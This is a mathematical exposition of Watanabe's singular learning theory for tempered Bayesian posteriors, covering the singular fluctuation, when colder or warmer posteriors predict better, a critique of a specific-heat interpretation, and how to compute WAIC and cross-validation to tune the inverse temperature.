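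In the original coordinates, the normalised noise approaches a different value along each line into the origin, so it has no value there. After the substitution, the coordinate $v$ gives the slope of the line, so the point $a=b=0$ becomes a set of points with $u=0$, one for each direction, and the noise has a definite value at each. In general, after such a change of variables, the noise is a continuous random function $\xi_n(u)$, even where $K=0$. By a central limit theorem for functions, it converges to a Gaussian process $\xi(u)$, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

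The last preparation is to magnify the excess loss by setting $t=nK$. The exponent $-n\beta K_n$ becomes $-\beta t+\beta\sqrt t\,\xi(u)$. The prior mass with excess loss below $t/n$ is proportional to $t^\lambda$ in the limit, so its density in $t$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior therefore approaches a distribution over $t$ and the position $u$ on the set of best parameters, with density proportional to

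$$t^{\lambda-1}\exp\!\big(-\beta t+\beta\sqrt t\,\xi(u)\big)$$

times a weight that depends only on $u$. Only the pieces with the smallest $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ and the largest multiplicity contribute. Watanabe's bound on the error of this approximation shrinks only like $1/\log n$, so the limit may be a rough guide at ordinary sample sizes.

### Two integrations by parts

Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over the limiting distribution. On a given dataset, $n$ times the Gibbs generalisation error tends to ⟨t⟩, and $n$ times the Gibbs training error tends to $\langle t-\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle$. Integrating by parts in $t$ gives

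$$\langle t\rangle=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}+\frac12\big\langle\sqrt t\,\xi(u)\big\rangle .$$

Adding the two Gibbs errors cancels the noise term and leaves $2\lambda/\beta$ for every realisation of ξ, so the sum is not random.

The remaining task is to average $\langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle$ over datasets. For a standard normal variable $g$ and a smooth function $F$ that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[gF(g)]=\mathbb{E}[F'(g)]$. Watanabe writes ξ as a sum of independent normal variables with coefficients that depend on $u$, and applies the identity to each. The derivative measures how far the posterior average moves when the noise changes a little. Because the noise enters the exponent multiplied by β, this response is β times a posterior variance. Added over all the normal variables, these variances are the limit of the functional variance, so

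$$\mathbb{E}\big\langle\sqrt t\,\xi(u)\big\rangle=\beta\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V]=2\nu(\beta).$$

Substituting this into the expressions for the Gibbs errors gives λ/β + ν for generalisation and λ/β − ν for training.

For Bayes prediction, expand the logarithm of the averaged density to second order:

$$-\log\mathbb{E}_w\big[e^{-f(x,w)}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_w[f(x,w)]-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_w[f(x,w)].$$

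Averaging densities therefore improves on the Gibbs loss by half the posterior variance of the log density. The average improvement over the training data is $V/(2n)$, whose expectation is $\nu/(\beta n)$ to leading order, and the average over new data has the same limit. Subtracting the average improvement from each Gibbs error gives the corresponding Bayes error.

### Conditions for the formulas

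The proof in the 2007 preprint assumes a correct model. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, extended the result to regular misspecified models. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, then treated models that are both misspecified and singular. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* uses the same general conditions:

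- The parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), and analytic functions describe its boundary. An analytic function is one that equals its own power series near each point.
- The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a smooth positive one. Watanabe warns that if the prior vanishes like $e^{-1/\|w\|^2}$ at the only true parameter, the errors may not be proportional to $1/n$.
- The log density ratio is analytic in $w$ and has enough finite moments, at least six.
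- Near the best parameters, the mean square of the log density ratio is at most a fixed multiple of the excess loss $K(w)$.

Watanabe also assumes that all the best parameters give the same density $p_0$.

The bound on the mean square keeps the sampling noise in proportion to the excess loss, and the proof relies on it when dividing $f$ by the square root of $K$. The bound holds automatically if the model is regular or contains the true distribution. A model that is both misspecified and singular can violate it, as in an example from Watanabe. The data are standard normal in the plane, and the model's densities are normal with the same covariance but with means on the curve $(a,\sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$. The squared distance of such a mean from the origin is $1+a^4$, so near $a=0$ the curve is almost a circle centred at the origin. Moving along it there changes the density noticeably but barely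 changes the expected loss. The excess loss is $a^4/2$, while $\mathbb{E}_X[f^2]$ is about $a^2$.

Here the errors shrink like $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$. The Bayes generalisation error is proportional to $\tfrac12-1/\beta$, which is negative at β = 1 and positive above β = 2, so a warmer posterior (smaller β) predicts better throughout the range of fixed β. The gap between training and generalisation loss is still $\beta\mathbb{E}[V]/n$ to leading order, but $V$ grows like $n^{1/3}$ instead of converging.

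Even when all the conditions hold, the formulas are approximations for large $n$ at fixed β, and they need a larger sample to be accurate when β is very small. For the normal mean with a flat prior, the table gives a Bayes generalisation error of 0.025 at $n=20$ for any β. But at β = 0.1 the 20 observations carry the weight of only two in the posterior, and the exact error is 0.053. At $n=2000$ and the same β, the exact error is within 2% of the formula.

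### Cooling and the training loss

One effect of β needs no large-sample theory. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss of parameter $w$ on the training data. Raising β slightly multiplies the posterior by a factor that favours parameters with a low $L_n(w)$. Differentiating the posterior average gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_w[L_n(w)]=-n\,\mathrm{Var}_w[L_n(w)].$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of the Gibbs training loss. Because a variance is never negative, this loss cannot rise as β increases, on any dataset and in any model for which these averages are finite. For the normal mean with a flat prior and $n=20$, it exceeds the loss at $\bar x$ by 0.25 at β = 0.1, 0.025 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 10.

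By the same calculation, the derivative of the Gibbs generalisation loss with respect to the inverse temperature is $-n$ times the posterior covariance between $L_n(w)$ and the expected loss $L(w)$. Cooling therefore reduces the generalisation loss when parameters that fit the sample better also tend to have a lower expected loss, and increases it when the covariance is negative.

The Bayes training loss does not always fall as β increases. Increasing β shifts the posterior towards densities that fit the training data better, but it also reduces the variety among the densities that Bayes prediction averages. In some misspecified models the reduced variety has the larger effect, and the Bayes training loss rises with β.

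### When a colder posterior predicts better

The formulas also determine which values of β improve on ordinary Bayes. This consequence is not a theorem that Watanabe states, but it takes one line of algebra. Subtracting the Bayes generalisation error at β = 1 from the error at β, and multiplying by $n$, gives

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta}+\nu(\beta)\Big)-\lambda=\Big(\frac1\beta-1\Big)\big(\lambda-\nu(\beta)\big).$$

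The expected error is therefore lower than that of ordinary Bayes (β = 1) if β is above 1 and ν(β) is below λ, or if β is below 1 and ν(β) is above λ.

Near β = 1 a single value of ν is enough. The derivative of $n$ times the error is

$$-\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta^2}+\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\nu'(\beta),$$

and the last term vanishes at β = 1, leaving a slope of ν(1) − λ. Slightly colder posteriors predict better if ν(1) is below λ, and slightly warmer ones do if it is above. If ν(1) equals λ, small changes in β have no first-order effect.

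The quantity λ − ν(1) is also $n$ times the expected Gibbs training error at β = 1. If it is positive, a parameter drawn from the ordinary posterior typically fits the training data worse than the best density $p_0$. The ordinary posterior is then too spread out, and raising β above 1 improves predictions. If λ − ν(1) is negative, draws typically fit the training data better than $p_0$, and lowering β below 1 improves them.

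*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) also links cooling to underfitting. It defines a cold posterior effect as a negative derivative of the Bayes loss at β = 1, and argues that the ordinary posterior then underfits because lowering the temperature can improve both the training and test losses. In Watanabe's theory, the corresponding condition for the average over datasets is ν(1) < λ.

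A best β strictly between zero and infinity requires the derivative to vanish, which means

$$\lambda-\nu(\beta)=\beta(\beta-1)\,\nu'(\beta).$$

If ν does not vary with β, the right-hand side is zero. Then either every β gives the same error to order $1/n$, or the error only rises or only falls as β increases over the whole range. There can be a single best β at this order only if ν varies with β, which happens only in singular models.

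This is consistent with Aitchison's theorem, under which β = 1 has the lowest expected loss when the truth is drawn from the prior. In the product model, the truth is singular only if $a$ or $b$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. The theorem therefore does not rule out another β doing better at such a truth.

In the cold limit, the posterior concentrates where the random function ξ is largest. The generalisation error of maximum likelihood then depends on the maximum of ξ over the set of best parameters. That maximum can be large, so Watanabe considers maximum likelihood unsuitable for singular models.

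### Regular models

In a regular model λ is $d/2$, and two matrices, taken at the best parameter $w_0$, determine ν:

$$I=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\nabla\log p(X\mid w_0)\,\nabla\log p(X\mid w_0)^{\top}\big],\qquad J=-\mathbb{E}_X\big[\nabla^2\log p(X\mid w_0)\big].$$

$I$ measures how much the gradient of the log likelihood varies from one observation to the next, and $J$ is the Hessian of the expected loss. Watanabe proves that

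$$\nu=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$$

at every β. The 2010 paper on cross-validation omits the factor of one half in its discussion of this case.

If the model is correct, $I=J$, so the trace is $d$ and $λ = ν = d/2$. The Bayes generalisation error is then $d/(2n)$ at every $β$, and the training error is $-d/(2n)$. The generalisation error of Gibbs prediction still depends on $β$ and equals $\tfrac{d}{2n}(1+1/\beta)$.

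The prior can still make one β better than another, but only through terms of order $1/n^2$. For the normal mean with a standard normal prior and a true mean of 3, the error at β = 1 is 29% above the error at the best β when $n=20$, and about 0.3% above it when $n=2000$.

For a misspecified model, write $T=\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$. The Bayes generalisation error times $n$ is

$$\frac{d+T(\beta-1)}{2\beta}=\frac T2+\frac{d-T}{2\beta}.$$

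The centre of the posterior differs from $w_0$ because the sample is finite, and this adds $T/2$ to the loss at any temperature. The width of the posterior adds $d/(2\beta)$ to the loss of a single draw. Averaging the densities over the posterior reduces the loss by $T/(2\beta)$. In a correct model, the last two terms cancel.

If $T$ is below $d$, the posterior's width adds more error than averaging removes, so the error falls steadily as β increases and colder posteriors predict better. The error rises steadily with β if $T$ is above $d$. At β = 1 it is $d/(2n)$ whatever the value of $T$. Watanabe's paper gives the correct formula and a correct example, a normal mean whose data have a different variance from the model's, but its discussion reverses the direction of the effect.

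As another example, suppose we fit a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, to counts whose variance differs from their mean. The model has one parameter, and $T$ works out to be the true variance divided by the true mean. The table shows $n$ times the Bayes generalisation error.

| Variance ÷ mean | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
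| 1 (correct model) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

When the counts have more variance than a Poisson distribution with the same mean, averaging over a wide posterior adds some of the missing variance. At β = 0.5 the averaged density predicts better than the best Poisson distribution, so the error is negative. When the counts have less variance than the model, the extra width makes the predictions worse.

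The Bayes training error times $n$ is lower than each entry by exactly $T$. In a regular model, changing β therefore changes the training and generalisation errors by the same amount to order $1/n$. For the counts with a ratio of 3, raising β from 1 to 2 increases both errors by $0.5/n$. In a singular model, the gap between the two errors is $2\nu(\beta)/n$, which can grow or shrink as β changes.

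Gibbs prediction does not benefit from averaging. Its generalisation error in a regular model is $(d/\beta+T)/(2n)$, which falls as β rises, even when the model is misspecified. SafeBayes also scores each β by Gibbs loss, yet it chose values below 1 in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression. The results differ because the formula describes a posterior that has already contracted around the best density, whereas the regression failed while the posterior still favoured the wrong models.

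The formula for the misspecified case also does not identify a best warm temperature. When $T$ exceeds $d$, the predicted error falls without limit as β approaches zero, but the formula is valid only while βn is large. At any fixed β, the gain over ordinary Bayes is of order $1/n$, so it vanishes as $n$ grows. For the gain to persist, β would have to shrink roughly like $1/n$, which would keep the width of the posterior fixed as $n$ grows.

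## The singular fluctuation and how it changes with temperature

At β = 1, λ alone determines the expected Bayes generalisation error. At other inverse temperatures the error also depends on the singular fluctuation ν(β), so λ only bounds it. At β = 2 the error is $(\lambda+\nu(2))/(2n)$, which is at least $\lambda/(2n)$ but has no upper bound in terms of λ. At β = 1/2 it is $(2\lambda-\nu(1/2))/n$, which in a correct model can lie anywhere between 0 and $2\lambda/n$. Plotting the error against β therefore requires knowing how ν varies with β.

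The functional variance $V$, from which ν comes, measures how much the log density of each training point varies across posterior draws. Two draws with very different parameters contribute nothing to $V$ if they assign the same density to every training point. Watanabe notes that ν is a birational invariant, so rewriting the model in new coordinates leaves it unchanged.

The gap between the Bayes training and generalisation errors is $2\nu/n$, so $2\nu$ acts as an effective number of parameters for overfitting. In a regular model, $2\nu$ equals Akaike's penalty $d$ if the model is correct and Takeuchi's penalty $\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$ if it is misspecified. Watanabe also proved that $\beta V$ and the usual estimate of Takeuchi's penalty differ by only about $1/n$ on a given dataset, although each varies by about $1/\sqrt n$ between datasets.

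### Which values are known

Researchers have worked out λ for reduced rank regressions, normal mixtures, Boltzmann machines and several other singular models, but there is no comparable list for ν. Watanabe's 2010 summary of solved cases gives both constants for regular models and only λ for correctly specified singular models, and it lists both as unknown for misspecified singular models. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes the relation of ν to singularity theory as "still unknown".

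ν is hard to calculate because, unlike λ, it depends on the sampling noise $\xi(u)$ over the whole set of best parameters. Calculating it means finding a posterior variance for each realisation of $\xi(u)$, then averaging over realisations. This average seldom has a closed form because the posterior's normalising constant is also random.

This problem arises in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*. WBIC estimates the free energy at β = 1 from a posterior at β = 1/log n, and the equation linking it to WAIC contains ν(1/log n). The paper has no formula for that term, so it substitutes the functional variance at the same temperature. It also substitutes an estimate of λ, and the resulting error may grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, while ν(β) at a fixed β is a constant.

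Some singular models are easy to analyse despite their redundant parameters. Swapping the labels of two distinct mixture components gives another optimal parameter, but Watanabe points out that in the regular misspecified case the posterior looks the same near each optimum, so one can treat the optimum as unique. The same reasoning applies to a correctly specified mixture with distinct components, and to a reduced rank regression whose fitted rank equals the true rank, since its optimal parameters form a smooth surface without crossings. If such a model is correctly specified, ν is half the number of identifiable parameters at every β.

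A model with one parameter is enough to make ν vary:

$$y=a^3x+\text{noise},$$

with standard normal noise, an input of mean square 1, a uniform prior for $a$ on $[-1,1]$ and a true slope of zero. The best parameter, $a=0$, is unique, but the Hessian is zero there, so the model is singular. The excess loss is $a^6/2$, which gives λ = 1/6.

The slope $c=a^3$ has a prior density proportional to $|c|^{-2/3}$, with a sharp peak at zero. Let $g$ be $\sqrt n$ times the least-squares slope, which is approximately standard normal over datasets. The posterior density of $u=\sqrt n\,c$ is then proportional to

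$$|u|^{-2/3}\,e^{-\beta(u-g)^2/2},$$

and $V$ approaches the variance of $u$. Averaging numerically over $g$ gives these large-sample values:

| β | ν(β) | Bayes generalisation error × n |
|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a warm posterior, the prior's peak keeps the slope near zero, and ν is close to λ. A cold posterior is a narrow normal distribution around the least-squares slope, as in a regular model with one parameter, and ν approaches 1/2. Assuming that ν equals λ would give a predicted error of 0.17/n at every temperature. Warm posteriors do well here because the true slope is exactly at the prior's peak. If the true slope were any other fixed value inside the range, the model would be regular and ν would be 1/2 at every β.

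There is also a general upper bound for warm posteriors. In a correct model the Bayes generalisation error cannot be negative, so the error formula requires

$$\nu(\beta)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\beta}\qquad\text{for }\beta<1.$$

At β = 1/2 this allows ν to be as large as 2λ, and at β = 1 it gives no limit.

### Two variances of the log likelihood

The posterior variance of the total log likelihood, $-nL_n(w)$, is easy to confuse with $V$, but it also includes the covariances between the log likelihoods of different points. These covariances are not zero, even though the data points are independent, because the log likelihoods all depend on the same random $w$.

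For the normal mean with a flat prior, $\mu=\bar x+\varepsilon$, where ε has variance $1/(\beta n)$. The log likelihood of point $i$ changes by $(x_i-\bar x)\varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. To first order, increasing μ improves the fit to points above $\bar x$ and worsens the fit to points below it. These linear terms sum to zero, so the total log likelihood changes by $-\tfrac n2\varepsilon^2$. At $n=20$ and β = 1, the expected functional variance is 0.975 and the variance of the total log likelihood is 0.5.

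With $d$ parameters in a regular, correct model, the large-sample values are

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\to\frac d\beta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(nL_n)\big]\to\frac{d}{2\beta^2}.$$

They coincide only at β = 1/2. At β = 1 the functional variance is twice as large.

The free energy shows how the two are related in general. Its slope, $dF_n/d\beta$, is the posterior average of $nL_n(w)$, or $n$ times the Gibbs training loss. The expected slope is therefore

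$$nL_0+\frac\lambda\beta-\nu(\beta)$$

up to terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The second derivative of the free energy is minus the variance of the total log likelihood. If the derivative converges along with the slope itself, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(nL_n)\big]\to\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}+\nu'(\beta).$$

So ν appears in the slope of the free energy, and only its derivative appears in the curvature.

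Because a variance cannot be negative, $\nu'(\beta)\ge-\lambda/\beta^2$. For example, ν can fall by at most λ/2 between β = 1 and β = 2. The bound does not limit how fast ν can rise.

Watanabe kept the two variances apart in the 2010 paper, when comparing WAIC with a version of the deviance information criterion (DIC). At β = 1, WAIC adds $V/n$ to the Bayes training loss, and this DIC adds $2/n$ times the variance of the total. In a regular, correct model both corrections average $d/n$. In a correct singular model, the DIC overstates or understates the generalisation error, because Watanabe finds that its expected error is

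$$\frac{3\lambda-2\nu(1)+2\nu'(1)}{n}$$

instead of λ/n. Watanabe's estimates for a small tanh network, λ ≈ 5.6, ν(1) ≈ 7.9 and ν′(1) ≈ 3.6, imply a functional variance of 15.8 and a total variance of 9.2. The positive slope means that ν was rising with β there.

The total variance is more useful for estimating λ. Multiplied by β², it tends to $\lambda+\beta^2\nu'(\beta)$, and the second term approaches zero as the posterior gets very warm. The Imai estimator uses this quantity at β = 1/log n. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) tests it on a normal mixture with λ = 3/4 and on reduced rank regression, where exact values are available. Convergence is slow. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, a factor that is still 0.27 at a million observations.

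### Is the singular fluctuation a specific heat?

In physics, a system's heat capacity is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. It equals β² times the variance of the energy, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Specific heat is heat capacity per unit of material. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, proposes that ν is the specific heat of the posterior, which would give ν the statistical interpretation it has lacked.

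The proposal relies on an identity that equates the curvature of the free energy with half the functional variance $V$. The proof sketch correctly derives the variance of the total log likelihood, apart from a sign. It then replaces this with the sum of the single-point variances, which is valid only if the covariances add up to zero. This gives $V$ rather than $V/2$, and Plummer attributes the difference to a "constant factor arising from normalization".

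In a regular, correct model at β = 1, the stated identity gives the right magnitude, $d/2$, because the covariances happen to remove half of the functional variance $V$. At β = 2, half the functional variance is $d/4$, but the curvature has magnitude $d/8$. In a singular model the two sides differ even at β = 1, unless ν(1) = λ + ν′(1). If the energy is minus the log likelihood, the heat capacity is $\lambda+\beta^2\nu'(\beta)$. This equals λ in regular models, so the name "heat capacity" suits λ better.

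Plummer also reports that WAIC's correction equals twice the specific heat at β = 1 in three singular models, with ratios close to 1. This agreement follows from the definitions, because Plummer computed the "specific heat" in these comparisons from the functional variance, which is WAIC's correction, using the same posterior draws for both. It therefore doesn't test the identity or provide any evidence about the free energy.

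In a revised version of the paper, Plummer measured how ν changes with temperature by fitting two models, each to 200 observations, at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. One was a mixture of two normals with true means −1 and 1, and the other was a reduced rank regression with eight inputs, six outputs, and a fitted and true rank of 2. In both, the estimated ν fell smoothly as β rose, as did the posterior variance of features such as the size of the regression matrix.

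Large-sample theory predicts that ν stays at 12.5 for every β instead of falling, because both models have only the harmless kind of redundancy. The rank-2 matrices of that size have 24 free dimensions and the unknown noise level adds one, so ν should be half of 25.

One possible explanation is the scaling of the estimator. Watanabe's definition multiplies $V$ by β/2, but Plummer's papers contain several formulas, including one with β²/2 and others with 1/2. The table shows the value each scaling would give in a regular, correct model with $d$ parameters.

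| Quantity | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β/2 × functional variance (Watanabe's ν) | $d/2$ | $d/2$ | $d/2$ |
| β²/2 × functional variance | $d/8$ | $d/2$ | $d$ |
| β²/2 × total variance | $d/4$ | $d/4$ | $d/4$ |
| 1/2 × functional variance | $2d$ | $d/2$ | $d/4$ |
| 1/2 × total variance | $4d$ | $d/4$ | $d/16$ |

Plummer's appendix treats the second and third rows as equal. Only the last two rows fall as β rises, because they omit the factor of β. Finite samples can also produce a fall, though probably a smaller one. For the normal mean with $n=20$, the exact average of $\beta V/2$ falls from 0.525 at β = 0.25 to 0.481 at β = 2. Under either explanation, the experiments would not be evidence that ν itself falls with β. In the cubic model and the tanh network, ν rises with β.

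Some of the original version's experiments use models whose redundancy is less harmless. In one, Plummer fitted two normal components to data from a single component. With a prior that favours an empty component, the estimated fluctuation peaked at an intermediate temperature. A prior that favoured equal weights more strongly removed the peak. This variation with temperature is plausibly real, but the uncertainty about the estimator's scaling applies here too.

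Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, lists the variance of the total log likelihood and the functional variance as separate quantities. It calls the first the heat capacity and identifies the second with WAIC's correction. It still describes ν as the curvature of the free energy, which does not follow from the separation. The paper's central identity is sound. It extends the derivative formulas for the Gibbs losses to any function $f$ of the parameters that does not itself depend on β:

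$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_w[f(w)]=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(f(w),-nL_n(w)\big).$$

Plummer uses this identity to study a mixture, a reduced rank regression and a network with ten hidden units. As β rose, the effective number of active units in the network fell, and β times the variance of that number peaked during the decline. These measurements describe how the posterior reorganises, whether or not the specific-heat interpretation holds. WAIC's correction also fell in all three models, but $V$ averages $2\nu/\beta$, so it falls as β rises even where ν is constant.

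Plummer's experiments also support the view that ν is unaffected by redundancy that does not change predictions. In a rank-1 matrix factorisation, which has the same scaling symmetry as the product model, the posterior stayed spread out along the redundant direction across a wide range of temperatures and sample sizes, while the fluctuation estimated from log likelihoods changed only mildly. Watanabe's definition implies this, because moving along such a direction does not change the log likelihood of any data point. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's description of ν as uncertainty along non-identifiable directions.

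## WAIC at any temperature, and how to minimise it

ν(β) is unknown for most singular models, so we cannot use the error formulas to choose a temperature for a real dataset. WAIC avoids this problem by estimating the generalisation loss from quantities we can compute at any β.

### From the equations of states to WAIC

By the first equation of states, the Bayes generalisation error exceeds the Bayes training error by 2β times the gap between the Gibbs and Bayes training errors. In 2007 Watanabe turned this into a criterion by replacing the errors with losses:

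$$\text{WAIC}=\mathrm{BL}_t+2\beta\,(\mathrm{GL}_t-\mathrm{BL}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{BL}_t$ and $\mathrm{GL}_t$ are the Bayes and Gibbs training losses. A second version adds the same correction to $\mathrm{GL}_t$ and estimates the Gibbs generalisation loss.

The replacement works because the unknown true density drops out. Each training loss is the training error plus $L_n$, which cancels in the gap between the two training losses. $L_n$ therefore enters WAIC only once, through the first term, and its average over datasets is $L_0$, matching the $L_0$ in the generalisation loss. In a correct model, $L_0$ is the entropy of the true distribution. On a single dataset, $L_n$ differs from $L_0$ by chance, which makes the level of WAIC noisy, but this difference is the same at every β and so cannot move the minimum.

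WAIC is unbiased to order $1/n$, which means that at any fixed β

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{WAIC}]=\mathbb{E}[\text{Bayes generalisation loss}]+o(1/n).$$

The errors that WAIC has to tell apart are themselves of order $1/n$, so a bias of that order would make it useless.

In the 2010 paper, Watanabe writes WAIC in terms of the functional variance:

$$\text{WAIC}=\mathrm{BL}_t+\frac{\beta V}{n}.$$

The later form agrees with the first to leading order, because averaging densities lowers the training loss by about $V/(2n)$. Below, "WAIC" means the later form.

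The factor β is easy to lose. Watanabe's 2012 paper gives WAIC as the training loss plus $V/n$, which is right there because the posterior is at β = 1. At other temperatures the shortened formula is badly wrong. In a regular, correct model with $d$ parameters, $V$ averages $d/\beta$, so the shortened criterion exceeds $L_0$ by an average of

$$\frac dn\Big(\frac1\beta-\frac12\Big).$$

That is $3d/(2n)$ at β = 0.5, $d/(2n)$ at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, while the true error is $d/(2n)$ throughout. Minimising this criterion would always select the coldest posterior available. Software that computes WAIC from a table of log likelihoods without taking β as an input must be using the β = 1 formula. If the program reports the variance term separately, multiplying that term by β corrects the result.

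### The link to leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss more directly. For each observation $X_i$, it forms the tempered posterior from the other $n-1$ observations at the same β and computes the Bayes loss on $X_i$. The average of these losses is the cross-validation loss, CV. Its expected value is exactly the expected generalisation loss for a sample of $n-1$ observations.

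Removing $X_i$ from the data amounts to dividing the posterior density by $p(X_i\mid w)^\beta$ and rescaling. The predictive density of $X_i$ given the other observations is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(X_i\mid w)^{1-\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(X_i\mid w)^{-\beta}\big]},$$

with both averages over the full posterior. Watanabe compares CV with WAIC by writing both in terms of a single function,

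$$C(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(X_i\mid w)^{\alpha}\big].$$

The Bayes training loss is $-C(1)$, the Gibbs training loss is $-C'(0)$, and $V/n$ is $C''(0)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CV}=C(-\beta)-C(1-\beta),\qquad \text{WAIC}=-C(1)+\beta\,C''(0).$$

Let $Y_k$ be the $k$-th derivative of $C$ at zero. This is the $k$-th cumulant of $\log p(X_i\mid w)$ over the posterior, averaged over the data points, so $Y_2$ is a variance and $Y_3$ measures skewness. Expanding both expressions around zero gives the same terms in $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The first difference appears in the third term:

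$$\mathrm{CV}-\text{WAIC}\approx\frac{\beta-\beta^2}{2}\,Y_3 .$$

For large $n$ the log density ratio varies by roughly $1/\sqrt n$ over the posterior, so $Y_k$ is at most of order $n^{-k/2}$ for $k\ge2$. The two criteria therefore differ by at most order $n^{-3/2}$ in general. At β = 1 the coefficient of $Y_3$ is zero, and the difference is about $Y_4/12$, which is of order $n^{-2}$. By the same expansion, the 2007 form of WAIC exceeds the later one by about $\beta Y_3/3$.

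Tuning β involves values other than 1, so only the weaker guarantee applies. That guarantee is still useful because expected errors at different temperatures typically differ by order $1/n$, which is $\sqrt n$ times larger than $n^{-3/2}$. Watanabe concludes that optimising a hyperparameter by WAIC is asymptotically equivalent to optimising it by cross-validation.

Watanabe tested the agreement at β = 1 with the small tanh network. He fitted a network with three hidden units to data from a network with one, using 100 datasets of 200 points each. Across datasets, the correlation between WAIC and CV was 0.996. On the error scale, WAIC averaged 0.0278 and CV averaged 0.0298, while the average generalisation error was 0.0264.

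Agreement is worse in small samples at extreme temperatures. For the normal mean with a flat prior and $n=20$, the averages over datasets have exact values:

| β | Bayes generalisation error | WAIC, 2007 form | WAIC, later form | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0527 | 0.0605 | 0.0794 | 0.0563 |
| 1 | 0.0244 | 0.0232 | 0.0255 | 0.0256 |
| 10 | 0.0249 | 0.0225 | 0.0228 | 0.0262 |

All columns are on the error scale. The bias of the later form is about $(3/(2\beta)-1)/n^2$ here, so it changes sign at β = 1.5. Because the bias varies with β, WAIC can favour the wrong β. On average it is lower at β = 10 than at β = 1, although the true error is slightly higher at β = 10. At β = 1 the bias is about $1/(2n^2)$. This agrees with the order $1/n^2$ that Watanabe stated in 2012, but not with the $o(1/n^2)$ that *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* gives for the same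 quantity.

### Importance sampling and its variance

Exact cross-validation needs $n$ posteriors at every temperature. Importance sampling needs only one. Given draws $w_1,\dots,w_S$ from the full tempered posterior, it estimates the predictive density of $X_i$ by

$$\frac{\sum_s p(X_i\mid w_s)\,p(X_i\mid w_s)^{-\beta}}{\sum_s p(X_i\mid w_s)^{-\beta}} .$$

Each draw has weight $p(X_i\mid w_s)^{-\beta}$, so the draws that fit $X_i$ worst get the most weight. If the posterior without $X_i$ is far from the full posterior, a few draws get nearly all the weight and the estimate is unstable.

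A colder posterior makes this worse. For the normal mean with a flat prior and $n=20$, removing an observation 3 above the sample mean shifts the posterior mean by 0.16. This shift is 0.7 posterior standard deviations at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 10. The uneven weights reduce the effective number of draws by a factor of about 1.7 at β = 1 and about 190 at β = 10.

The weights can even have infinite variance. Their second moment involves an integral in which the likelihood of $X_i$ is raised to the power −β instead of β, and this integral may diverge. In linear regression with known noise and a flat prior, it diverges at every β if the point's leverage, the rate at which its fitted value changes with its observed value, is at least one half. Watanabe assumes a compact parameter space, which makes these variances finite, but a finite variance may still be too large for the number of draws.

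A simple warning sign is a large variance of the log weight, which equals β² times the posterior variance of $\log p(X_i\mid w)$. In the example it is 0.45 at β = 1 and 4.5 at β = 10. WAIC uses no weights, but its match with cross-validation depends on an expansion in the same quantity, so a large value is a reason to distrust both WAIC and the weighted cross-validation estimate. The remedy is to refit the model without $X_i$.

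### The tuning procedure

Watanabe's suggestion amounts to the following procedure.

1. Choose a grid of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and including β = 1. If the lowest WAIC falls at an end of the grid, extend the grid.
2. Draw a sample from the tempered posterior at each β, leaving the prior untempered.
3. For every draw $w_s$ and every observation $X_i$, store $\log p(X_i\mid w_s)$ without multiplying it by β.
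4. For each observation, compute minus the log of the average density over draws, and add β times the variance of the log density over draws. The average of these $n$ values is WAIC.
5. Compare each β with β = 1 observation by observation. Take the difference between the two values for each observation, then the mean of the differences and its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.
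6. Choose the β with the lowest WAIC, and predict with the average density over the draws at that β.

The pairing in step 5 matters because most of the noise in WAIC is common to all temperatures. For the normal mean at $n=20$, WAIC at β = 1 has a standard error of about 0.16. The paired difference between β = 10 and β = 1 has a standard error of about 0.006, which is still more than ten times the true difference in expected loss.

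Step 6 is for users who want Bayes prediction and care about log loss. Someone who will predict with a single draw should minimise the Gibbs version of WAIC instead. Ng and colleagues show that, for a normal mean, the best temperature depends on the measure of predictive accuracy as well as on the truth, the model and the prior.

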